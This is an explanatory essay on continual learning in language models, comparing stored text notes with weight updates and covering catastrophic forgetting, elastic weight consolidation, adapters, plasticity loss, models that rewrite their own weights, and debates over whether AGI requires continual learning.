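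Even a correct note may not be enough for a model to perform well. In another of Li and colleagues' games, the player assigns guests to rooms in a haunted inn. Opus 5 stated the relevant rules correctly but gave away rooms without thinking ahead, leaving no safe room for a later guest. It planned better on the next attempt. Some skills are also hard to write down. An experienced tax inspector may recognise a suspicious return without being able to list the signs, and a model that learns only through notes could have trouble learning that kind of judgement.

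### When text is enough

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, published in July 2026, directly compared storing text with changing a model's weights. It tested eight methods on four kinds of change, mostly using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two methods changed only text. GEPA rewrites the model's standing instructions, and ACE adds and removes entries in a playbook. Four other methods trained the weights, and the remaining two compressed information into small added components or temporary weight changes.

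| What changes | Changing the text | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: using tools, then finance, then biology | Fast gains, mostly lost when the subject changed | One method ended at or above its starting score in all three |
| Some facts, as Wikipedia is updated | Largest gains on new facts, but worse on unchanged ones | Reinforcement learning had smaller gains and did less damage |
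| Slow trends in company reports, over six years | Worse predictions for future years | Two methods improved predictions for future years |
| A web page, as the agent's own actions alter it | Improved | Improved |

GEPA's score on the finance questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back after the biology stage. On the changing facts, its score for new facts rose from 0.18 to 0.24 (out of 1) over three monthly updates, while its score for unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Changing the weights could cause a larger loss. One such method, which trains the model to stay close to its previous version, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on the unchanged facts, even though it did best at accumulating subjects.

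The company-report task is the best evidence that some skills don't fit into notes. The model had to predict from an annual report whether a share price would rise over the next 30 days. Each report contains a very weak signal, so a method has to combine signals from many reports. GEPA added generic advice about analysing finances to the instructions, and the predictions for later years got worse.

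The text playbook worked well on the web tasks, where an agent might create an email label, rename it and then apply it. On three-step tasks, it raised Qwen-32B's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the smaller Qwen-8B's success rate from zero to 40.0%, but that model learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts rather than from its own experience.

The researchers conclude that text-based methods alone are insufficient for most kinds of change. This held in their experiments, but both text methods put one document into the context every time, and none of the eight methods searched a large store for relevant notes. A store that replaced only outdated facts might well have avoided the losses on unchanged ones. The study also used small models without step-by-step reasoning, and a frontier model would probably write better notes. The study is therefore good evidence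 that one constantly edited prompt is a poor memory, but weaker evidence that products like Codex need to change their weights.

### Whether memory counts as learning

Stored notes count as continual learning under the broader definitions but not under Barez's, and the July study partly supports both positions. Its protocol allows any kind of update, including edited prompts, but the study also says that the failures of prompting call for "actual learning".

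The better argument against counting stored memory as learning is that notes leave the model's underlying ability unchanged. A thousand notes on chess may not make a weak player strong, because the player still has to find the right note and work out what it implies on the board. A weaker argument is that someone who looks up a phone number in an address book hasn't learned it, since they can't make the call without the book. But a model also loses what it learned through training if its developer restores an older checkpoint, so being removable can't distinguish memory from learning.

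The distinction hardly matters for a fact or a simple rule, because an assistant that reliably finds and follows the laptop rule does the same work as one with the rule in its weights. For complicated skills, the evidence so far suggests that notes help some agents a lot, but it doesn't show the limits of that help. The broad definition seems more useful for oversight, because a new skill file can change what a system does even if its weights haven't changed since testing.

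### What text memory offers an overseer

An overseer can read, correct and delete notes, as the head of accounts could with the laptop rule. They can also run the same request with and without a note to measure its effect. Users can do some of this too. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that people can tell its personal agent, which Muse Wonder is due to power, to forget specific things it has learned.

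A note's effect is harder to predict from its text. Piao and colleagues had a language model rate skill files only by reading them. When it compared finished skills, its ranking agreed with the test results for 108 of 126 pairs, or 86%. But it was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit. It rated both the rule about summary files and an earlier edit as harmful, although the earlier edit had raised the score on new tasks by ten points. An overseer who approves each change by reading it would make similar mistakes, so important changes need a test run.

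Complete records would also be much harder to review than short rules, even though they sometimes support better learning. If Codex's earlier context windows remain searchable, deleting a note presumably doesn't delete the conversation it came from, so the agent could find the same information again. Cartridges, one of the compression methods in the July study, stores memory not as text but as numbers that the model can use and a person can't read.

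Privacy protections can stop overseers from reading an agent's memory, even when it is written in plain text. In September Meta announced a version of Muse that would encrypt a person's data and conversations with a key only that person holds, so that Meta could not access them. This would protect users' privacy, but the company also couldn't inspect what the agent had stored about them or check it for harmful instructions.

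## Learning after release by changing the weights

Notes work for facts and simple rules, but a skill that nobody can write down has to go into the weights. Developers know how to change weights, since they do it for months before release. But a network stores all its abilities in the same weights, so training that adds one ability can damage others.

### Why new training erases old abilities

A network with two weights, w1 and w2, is enough to show the problem. Its loss on task A is (w1 − 1)², so any setting with w1 = 1 solves A. Its loss on task B is (w1 + w2 + 1)², so any setting with w1 + w2 = −1 solves B. Suppose training on A has left the weights at (1, 0).

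The developer now trains the network on B alone. Both weights affect B's loss equally, so gradient descent (the usual training method) reduces both by the same amount and ends at (0, −1), which solves B. But w1 is no longer 1, so the loss on A has risen from 0 to 1. The new training data contained nothing about A, so training did not penalise the change to w1.

The network could have learned B without losing A. Task A doesn't depend on w2, so a method that changed only w2 would end at (1, −2), which solves both tasks.

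Language models, which have billions of weights, have the same problem. An office assistant that trains overnight on corrections to laptop invoices might be worse at drafting letters the next morning. Transformer reports that researchers first observed this catastrophic forgetting in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and that larger language models may even forget more than smaller ones.

### Protecting the important weights

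Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a way to find and protect weights like w1 automatically. They called it elastic weight consolidation. While the network trains on B, the method minimises:

L(w) = L_B(w) + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)², summed over every weight i

L_B is the loss on B, and wᵢ* is the value weight i had after training on A. Fᵢ estimates how much A depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and it grows faster for weights that matter more to A.

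Near a solution, Fᵢ equals the second derivative of A's loss, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards when the weight moves. In the example, this derivative is 2 for w1 and 0 for w2, so the penalty is λ(w1 − 1)². Training on B then ends at (1, −2) for any positive λ.

Protecting every weight equally works much worse. If the penalty is (w1 − 1)² + w2², training ends at a compromise that solves neither task.

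| Training on B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | (1, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| No protection | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Equal protection for both weights | (0.33, −0.67) | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Protection for w1 only | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network that learned to read handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed order. When all the weights were protected equally, the network kept most of its skill at the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. Elastic weight consolidation let it learn a series of tasks with only a modest increase in errors.

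They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, switching from game to game. An agent could score at most 1 point per game, which it earned by playing at human level or better. Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1 out of 10, because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With the penalty, it learned several. The penalty was only part of the agent's design, which also kept recent experience from each game and reserved a few weights for each.

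The method works only if some setting of the weights solves both tasks. If B's loss were (w1 + 1)², solving B would require w1 to be −1, and no setting could solve both. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that large networks usually have a setting that does, since many different settings of the weights perform equally well.

It also takes memory. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) explains that the system has to store an old value and an importance estimate for every weight, either separately for each task or merged into one penalty. For a model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each, even the merged version adds 108 GB to the 54 GB that the weights take up. The importance estimates may also be wrong, because a language model has thousands of overlapping abilities instead of one task A, and someone who fine-tunes another company's model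 usually lacks the original data needed to measure which weights those abilities depend on. Still, the survey *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that penalties of this kind reduced the damage when researchers continued pretraining Google's Gemma 2.

### Replaying old data or adding new weights

In replay, the developer mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data, so a change that harms an old task immediately raises the loss. The developer doesn't have to estimate which weights matter. In the two-weight example, training on A and B together also ends at (1, −2). The survey describes replay as one of the most commonly used methods.

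Replay requires extra data and training. If half of each batch is old material, learning the same amount of new material takes about twice as much computing. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the amount of stored data grows with each one. Storing old data also raises privacy problems. An accounting firm's old invoices, for example, may contain details that its clients want deleted. A model can instead write its own practice examples of the old tasks, which avoids keeping the originals, but it then trains on any mistakes in those examples.

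A developer can also freeze the old weights and train new ones beside them. In the small example, the developer could add a third weight that is active only for B and set it to −2. This would leave performance on A unchanged even if the two tasks conflicted.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the most popular version for language models. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two smaller matrices, B and A, so the network uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W. These extra weights are stored in a small file called an adapter, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

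Adapters take little compute to train, but the system needs a way to choose the right one for each request. Their small size also limits what they can store. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. If each subject has its own adapter, improving one doesn't automatically improve the others.

### When a network stops learning

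A network can also become worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed this with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network to tell apart two randomly chosen categories, then trained the same network on another pair. An early version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes a sequence of 2,000 such tasks.

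A 2023 preprint of *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* reports that a network trained on a long series of tasks was right about 89% of the time on an early task, but only 77% on the 2,000th. The later score is about as good as that of a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels. Each score is for the task the network had just practised, so it measures how well the network could still learn, not how much it remembered of earlier tasks. The same decline occurred with many types of network and training method.

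One cause is that some units get stuck at zero. If a unit outputs zero for every image, the training algorithm gets no signal about how to change its weights, so its output stays at zero. As more units get stuck, the network has fewer left to learn with.

Keeping the weights small during training helped a lot, particularly when combined with small random changes to them. Dohare and colleagues also developed continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of the least-used units after each example. With this method, the network appeared able to keep learning indefinitely. But in the experiment, the network only had to do well on its current task. An office assistant might need a rarely active unit once a year for the annual accounts, and resetting that unit could cause the forgetting that other methods try to prevent.

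*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) later found the same problem in agents that learn from their own latest attempts, and several remedies from other settings failed there. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the training loss becoming nearly flat in most directions, which leaves gradient descent little slope to follow. That study also removed the fresh final layer that the original experiment had added at the start of every task, which had made learning easier.

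It is unclear how soon this would affect a large language model, because the networks in these experiments were small and started from random weights. A model that trained once a day would take five and a half years to complete 2,000 rounds, while one that trained after every correction could reach that number within hours. Jiang and colleagues list loss of plasticity first among three long-term challenges for companies that keep updating language models.

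### Training on text the model writes itself

A model working in an office would also have very little text to learn from. Pretraining data repeats a common fact in thousands of wordings, but a firm's accounting manual may state its laptop rule only once. Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), identifies difficulty learning from small, specialised collections of text as one of the main limits on today's models.

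SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), gets more out of such material by having the model write its own training text. The model reads a passage and writes, for example, a list of its implications. From the laptop rule, it might write that a €900 laptop is an expense and a €1,200 laptop is an asset. The system fine-tunes the model on this text, then asks it questions about the passage without showing the passage again. It tries several candidate texts and rewards the one that led to the largest improvement, so the model gradually gets better at writing material to learn from. MIT News quotes Zweiger comparing this material to a study sheet.

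In the main test, a model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before it trained on the passages. Fine-tuning on the passages raised this only to 33.5%. Fine-tuning on text the model wrote after SEAL's reward training raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with text written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

SEAL doesn't solve forgetting. When the model learned one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages got worse. The reward also depends on questions with known answers for each training passage. Testing one candidate text took 30 to 45 seconds because the system had to fine-tune a model each time, so a firm with thousands of documents would need a lot of computing to find out which candidate texts work.

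### Weights that change for a short time

SEAL's second experiment used test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights for one problem and discards the changes afterwards. For a grid puzzle like those in ARC, the system rotates, mirrors or otherwise varies the puzzle's solved examples, fine-tunes an adapter on these variations, and then attempts the unsolved grid. The model can also choose how fast it learns and how many times it goes through the data.

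A model with a billion weights solved none of the test puzzles from the examples alone. When it chose its own training settings, 20% of its attempts succeeded, rising to 72.5% after SEAL's reward training. There were only eight test puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a small model could solve them with good settings. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek, one of SEAL's developers, had worked with other colleagues on test-time training, which enabled an 8-billion-weight model to solve 53% of the full set of public ARC puzzles.

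Test-time training avoids long-term forgetting because the changes to the weights are discarded after each puzzle. This means that solving one puzzle doesn't make the model better at the next, so the method is more like in-context learning than like an employee gaining experience.

Google has designed networks in which some of the weights keep changing during use. Transformer describes one of them, Titans, which Google first published in December 2024. Titans has a small memory module beside a larger network whose weights stay fixed. The module changes its own weights when the text contains something it did not predict well.

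In November 2025 Google followed this with nested learning, which treats a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Fast parts change after a short stretch of text and take in recent details, while slow parts change rarely and retain useful information for longer. Google's test system, Hope, predicted text better than ordinary transformers of the same size. But its largest version had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have, and predicting text well is only indirect evidence that a system could keep learning a job for months.

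### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

There is some evidence that the choice of training method can reduce forgetting without special protection against it. Reinforcement learning did less damage than imitation in the mathematics experiment by Huan and colleagues, and it did relatively little damage to knowledge of unchanged facts in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*.

Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal at MIT proposed an explanation in 2025. A new task usually has many solutions, just as every pair of weights that adds up to −1 solves B. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives, so it tends to reach a solution that changes the model's behaviour relatively little.

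They found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones, and that the size of the change in the weights predicted it less well. The two-weight network illustrates why. Of all the solutions to B, the one that ruins A, (0, −1), is the closest to the starting weights, about 1.4 away. The harmless solution, (1, −2), is 2 away.

For a small test network, the researchers also constructed examples that solved the new task while staying as close as possible to the original behaviour. Training the network to imitate these examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from the examples a model learns from, and a developer could get the same advantage by choosing those examples well. The language and robotics experiments used models with 3 and 7 billion weights,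 and they don't show whether the advantage would last through hundreds of updates, over which small changes can add up.

### Editing weights without training

In a blog post on 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues, mostly at MIT, reported that some language models can improve a network by rewriting its weights directly. They described several examples and called the method weight-space programming. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) summarises their set-up and repeats much of the work with another model.

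In the best-known example, GPT-6 Astra tried to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 800 million weights. Astra could read and change the weights with Python programs and run the small model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, but could not train it. In 85 of the first 96 test answers, the small model repeated itself until it ran out of space, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report.

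Astra searched the model's internal activity for the source of the repetition. At each token, every layer adds to a list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. Astra found a pattern in these numbers that correlated with the repetition and traced it to two layers. It then subtracted the pattern from 131,072 weights in those layers, or 0.016% of the total.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
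|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Answers cut off at the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. The small model could already do much of the mathematics but rarely finished an answer. In a comparison on Gemma 3 270M, which seldom gets stuck in loops, the best edit raised the mathematics score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

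Kundu gave the same small Qwen model to Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1%. Claude made completely different edits at the model's output. It changed how likely the model was to write "Wait" and to end its reasoning, and it scaled a final set of weights, which made the choice of words more random. Users can get the same randomness by raising the temperature, an ordinary text-generation setting. The scaling alone accounted for about a third of the mathematics gain and nearly all of the improvement in following instructions. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, likewise reports that the original gain shrinks sharply under other settings.

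The researchers also tested whether Astra could write a skill into weights from scratch. It wrote good networks for a simple version of the game Breakout, including mirrored and upside-down versions that its training could not have covered. But its networks for reading handwritten digits were right only 50% of the time, while a basic method that compares each image with an average of each digit was right 82% of the time, and a trained network 97%. Astra did well when it could turn a short set of rules into weights, such as a rule to move the paddle to where the ball will land. People can't easily reduce recognising a digit to rules. Learning through weights would be most useful for skills of this kind, but for now direct writing handles them worst.

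### A model that edits itself

Astra is thousands of times larger than the models it edited (Hindustan Times, *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*). *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported on 19 November that a model with 27 billion weights could improve itself.

The model, Qwen3.5-27B, received its own marked answers to practice maths problems. It could run programs on a copy of its weights, examine its internal activity, and compare its answers with and without an edit to the weights, but the software blocked all ordinary training. At the end of each session, the software tested the edit on a separate set of practice problems, and the model then either submitted or withdrew the edit.

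In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Its score on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 61.3% after the second session and to 63.8% after the eighth. The best edit made the model run out of space less often by adding the same number to one setting in each of its linear-attention layers.

An earlier session shows how the model looked for a useful change. It compared its internal activity in 20 answers that finished with 20 that didn't and calculated the average difference, a direction *u*. It then changed two matrices in the eighth layer according to this rule:

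W ← W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

This edit removes 5% of whatever the matrix writes in the direction *u*. It raised the score on new problems by only 1.1 points, to 58.3%. The model had first tried several edits in later layers, where the difference was larger, but these made things worse in its tests.

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so later edits did not build on earlier ones. The result is therefore much weaker evidence of lasting self-improvement than a steadily rising score suggests. The model also mostly corrected a failure to finish, as Astra had done for the smaller model. The test problems came from the same collection as the practice problems, so the 63.8% is weak evidence about whether the model gained new knowledge or how the edits affected other subjects.

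Smaller models in the same family did badly. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. The one with 4 billion broke its test copy and withdrew the changes at the end, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its score from 47.5% to zero. The last two had both added random numbers to their weights and did not respond sensibly when tests showed the harm.

Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the 27-billion-weight model by overwriting a small block of weights with noise, which reduced its score from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model, working on the copy, correctly identified the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, but it did the same to 19 healthy matrices. The copy's score recovered to 33.0%, whereas changing only the faulty matrix would have raised it to 55.0%.

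This fits a warning in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) that a successful edit may come from searching for something that works, without understanding the network. Users may not care as long as the edit helps, but this matters a good deal for oversight, because a model's explanation of its edit can't replace tests of what the edit does. One advantage of direct edits over training is that the program that made the change is short enough to read and reverse.

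### Why each user doesn't get separate weights

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any leading model updates its weights during use. Transformer reported in January that companies freeze the weights of frontier models at release, and Fan and colleagues still described this as normal practice in November. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of closed models, so the evidence is limited to what companies have disclosed.

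Customers can fine-tune some models themselves. Google's Vertex AI platform, for instance, lets them train LoRA adapters for Gemini, but the model still doesn't learn automatically from its work.

A company could in principle give every user their own copy of the model to teach. For a model with 27 billion weights, each copy would take 54 GB of storage, or 54,000 terabytes for a million users. Training also needs far more working memory than answering questions, because the system has to keep track of how each weight is changing. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 432 GB for this model.

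Running separate copies would be even more wasteful. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. When many people use the same weights, one read can serve dozens of them at once. If everyone had their own copy, the chip would read 54 GB separately for each person and spend most of its time waiting for data.

Adapters avoid most of these problems. Program-as-Weights, which turns written task descriptions into adapters, needs about 22 MB per adapter for a model with 0.6 billion weights. A million would take up about 22 terabytes, although adapters for larger models are bigger. The server can keep one shared model in memory and add each user's small correction to the model's calculations. Using separate adapters also keeps each user's lessons separate, so one firm's €1,000 limit for laptops doesn't replace another's €500 limit.

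Each adapter still has to be maintained separately. Any one of them might weaken the model's safety training, and testing one reveals little about the rest. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained on. As Jiang and colleagues describe, a firm must therefore either keep an ageing model or move to a better one and rebuild everything the old one had learned for the job. New models come out every few months, so a firm would face that choice often, and it could rebuild an adapter only if it had kept the corrections used to train the old one.

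## Whether AGI needs continual learning, and when it might arrive

As far as outsiders can tell, the leading models of 2026 reached their current abilities without updating their weights after release. Some researchers nevertheless think AGI won't arrive until models can learn from their own work. Others think continual learning is useful but optional, or that it will be easier to achieve than it looks.

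### Why some researchers call it a bottleneck

Patel made the best-known case for a bottleneck in a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building tools from language models to tidy his transcripts, pick clips and help him write essays. These tasks are short and involve only text, so they should suit a language model perfectly, but he rated the results five out of ten. He still hired people because they improve. His editors became extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. A model started making good suggestions after Patel had rewritten about four of its bad paragraphs, but when the session ended it lost everything it had learned.

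Patel doesn't think notes can solve this. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either. No student would play well on the first try, however good the instructions became. He estimated that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

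The saxophone comparison works best for skills that a model lacks entirely. A frozen model deployed at an accounting firm already has accounting skills, so it is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band. Notes on how the band plays each song could help that musician a lot.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast that November, Sutskever focused on how quickly people learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared us for this, since our ancestors depended on vision and movement for millions of years, but people also learn mathematics and programming well, which are far too recent for evolution to explain. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning than current AI, whose methods he expects to improve for a while and then "peter out". He said he had ideas about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them, so nobody outside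 his company can judge them.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The gaps he listed included continual learning, learning from a few examples, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed give a more general reason in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent has only an approximate picture of it and must keep updating it. This is a good argument that a frozen system will go out of date, but it doesn't establish how often the system must be updated or whether it must make the updates itself.

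### A design for a system that runs its own training

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that engineers currently do the learning for AI systems. Engineers choose the data, decide when a model should learn by predicting text and when by trial and error, check the results, and build a new model when the world changes. A child does most of this alone. The paper proposes a design with three parts.

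System A learns by observation, predicting missing or future parts of its input, as a language model does in pretraining. It handles huge amounts of data well, but it can't choose its data and struggles to tell causes from coincidences. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens, as a toddler learns to walk. It can find new solutions but often needs an enormous number of attempts. System A's predictions can reduce System B's trial and error, and System B's actions can collect the data System A most needs.

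System M (for "meta-control") controls when each part runs and what it learns from. It uses a few signals, such as prediction errors and uncertainty, to connect or disconnect the other parts. In the accounting firm's assistant, System M might detect repeated errors in predictions about laptop invoices and have the assistant ask the clerk about those invoices. It might then store the answer and replay the day's corrections overnight as training data.

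System M's own rules would stay fixed throughout the system's life, like an instinct. A slower process, modelled on evolution, would design them. If φ stands for the settings that a system starts life with, one life runs as follows:

(A₀, B₀, M) = Init(φ)

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment), repeated until the life ends

A fitness function then scores the whole life, and the outer process adjusts φ to improve the score. This would take a lot of computation, because each life provides only one data point about φ. Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of simulated lives with millions of examples in each, which is at least a trillion examples in total. The simulated world would also have to be realistic and run faster than real time.

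Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint and report no experiments with it. They write that fully autonomous systems able to learn a broad range of things are "probably decades away". Their standard is demanding, since they compare such systems with children who learn a whole language from experience. Simple versions of some of System M's functions already exist. The 27-billion-weight model that edited itself, for example, decided after each test whether to keep the edit. But people set up the session and chose the practice problems, so the model did not decide when to learn or what to learn from.

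### The case for doing without it

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied to Patel's argument on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025. He said ten million Nobel prizewinners who could never absorb new information would still make many breakthroughs in biology. He also thought continual learning was probably "not as difficult as it seems". Reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, and reinforcement learning had largely overcome it.

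The prizewinners show that AI could have enormous effects without continual learning, but not that such an AI would count as AGI, since a person who could learn nothing new would be badly impaired, however brilliant.

Amodei added that models already learn within the context window, and that nothing fundamental prevents a window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. But cost is a serious obstacle. That many words is about 130 million tokens, so one request that filled the window would cost about $1,300 at GPT-6 Astra's launch price, before discounts.

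Amodei and Patel continued the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026. Patel asked when AI would match a video editor who had spent six months learning his preferences. Amodei thought a sufficiently capable AI could study past interviews, the history of edits and viewers' comments, and ask the staff about the rest. He added that users of coding agents rarely complain that the agents lack experience at their company. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code itself stores much of what a newcomer has to learn, and he didn't know how many other jobs have anything like that. Amodei thought this showed that the context window can be enough, because a model can read code that a new programmer may need six months to understand.

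Their disagreement depends largely on how much of a job people have written down or could write down. A frozen model with a good memory could probably do a job whose rules and history are on file, as they are in a lot of software and accounting work. More reading helps less with skills that people learned by practice and can't explain.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI goes further than Amodei. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), he says that existing models are already AGI and that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. Transformer quotes his prediction that larger systems will give us something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) predicts more modestly that better memory and better use of long contexts will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. It also gives an example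 of a problem with such memory, in which the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note because it treated anything at the start of its context as important.

In a reply to Patel's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether human learning is so different from existing AI methods. He thinks people learn a job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree and expects both to shrink.

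### What monthly retraining would leave out

Companies could also release new versions more often. A developer could retrain its model every month on its customers' sessions, with the model relying on stored notes and a long context window in between. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a similar plan, in which Anthropic adds successful Claude Code sessions to the training data for a new model each month. The paper accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents but doesn't count it as continual learning.

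Such a system would handle many cases. It would know about last month's tax changes and could learn skills that thousands of customers use. The firm's laptop rule could stay in a file.

A system whose weights are updated once a month would be slow to learn skills that build on one another. If a job has five stages, and the weights have to absorb each stage before practice at the next one is useful, the system needs five months to learn the job. In that time, a person who improves a little every working day has about a hundred chances to build on earlier practice.

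It would also miss rare lessons. One firm's way of spotting a suspicious supplier might come up in a dozen sessions out of many millions. Current training methods usually need many examples to change a model's behaviour reliably, and training more often, even every night, wouldn't reduce the number needed.

Other lessons don't belong in a shared model, because they are private or because firms disagree, as with the €1,000 and €500 limits for laptops. People at the developer would also still choose which sessions count as successes, so the system would not be directing its own learning in the way Dupoux and colleagues want.

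Monthly retraining would therefore mainly leave out skills that are specific to one workplace and hard to put into words. Nobody has measured how much work depends on such skills, which helps explain why Patel and Lambert can draw opposite conclusions from the same models.

A shorter interval would help with the first problem. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, companies fine-tune their models weekly, and eventually daily, on more and more data from real work. One of its co-writers, replying to Patel, called this a "janky" solution that more elegant methods replace during 2027.

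### Whether the ingredients already exist

An overhang exists when the parts of a new capability are available but nobody has combined them, so progress could be sudden. Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) that continual learning may be in this position. Models store an enormous amount of knowledge in their weights and have an excellent short-term memory in the context window, but nothing moves from the context window into the weights. Google's Titans and nested learning might provide that connection.

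In one nested learning experiment, a model learned Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material. With ordinary in-context learning, it forgot Manchu once it started on Kalamang. It forgot less when the researchers added memory components that update at different speeds, and with three levels of memory it performed almost as well as if it had learned only one language.

Knoche compares the possible effect of continual learning to that of reasoning models. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person would need. This length had been doubling about every seven months, but from 2024 it doubled every four or five. Many people credit reinforcement learning for the faster growth, and Knoche thinks continual learning could speed it up again.

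The largest Titans model had only 760 million weights, and Knoche acknowledges that these methods may not scale. A reader of the essay argued that training data is also a problem, because hardly any of it shows someone failing, getting feedback and improving. Books and PDFs mostly contain finished work. A network could therefore have the machinery for continual learning and never learn to use it.

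By December 2026 no company had announced a leading model built this way. A company could have built one without announcing it, but the lack of an announcement is some evidence against the idea that existing methods only need more computing power.

Cost may be another reason for the delay. Patel estimated in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026) that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it produces more than 2,400 pieces of text at once from the same weights. A firm with 500 employees who each run five agents could just about reach that number with its own copy. A single user with a personal copy might need over a hundred times as much computing per answer. If continual learning requires changes to all the weights, big organisations will probably get it first.

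### Predictions and the record so far

The boldest prediction came from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who said that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. With less than four weeks of the year left, the public evidence is against him. The leading models still seem to have frozen weights, and even the best agent in *Continual Learning Exam* failed most of its series of assignments. Codex's notes and Meta's Active Memory are better described as progress than as a solution, though "satisfying" is vague enough that someone could count them.

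Patel's prediction for 2026 was closer. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that labs would probably release something they called continual learning and that it would be real progress, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Companies improved stored memory in 2026, although Meta marketed its version as memory, not as continual learning.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also drew conclusions from the labs' spending on practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this approach would be doomed if a human-like learner were close, since such a learner could pick up these skills at work. The inference is weak, because companies need products to sell in the meantime, and a learner that starts out good at Excel is more useful than one that doesn't.

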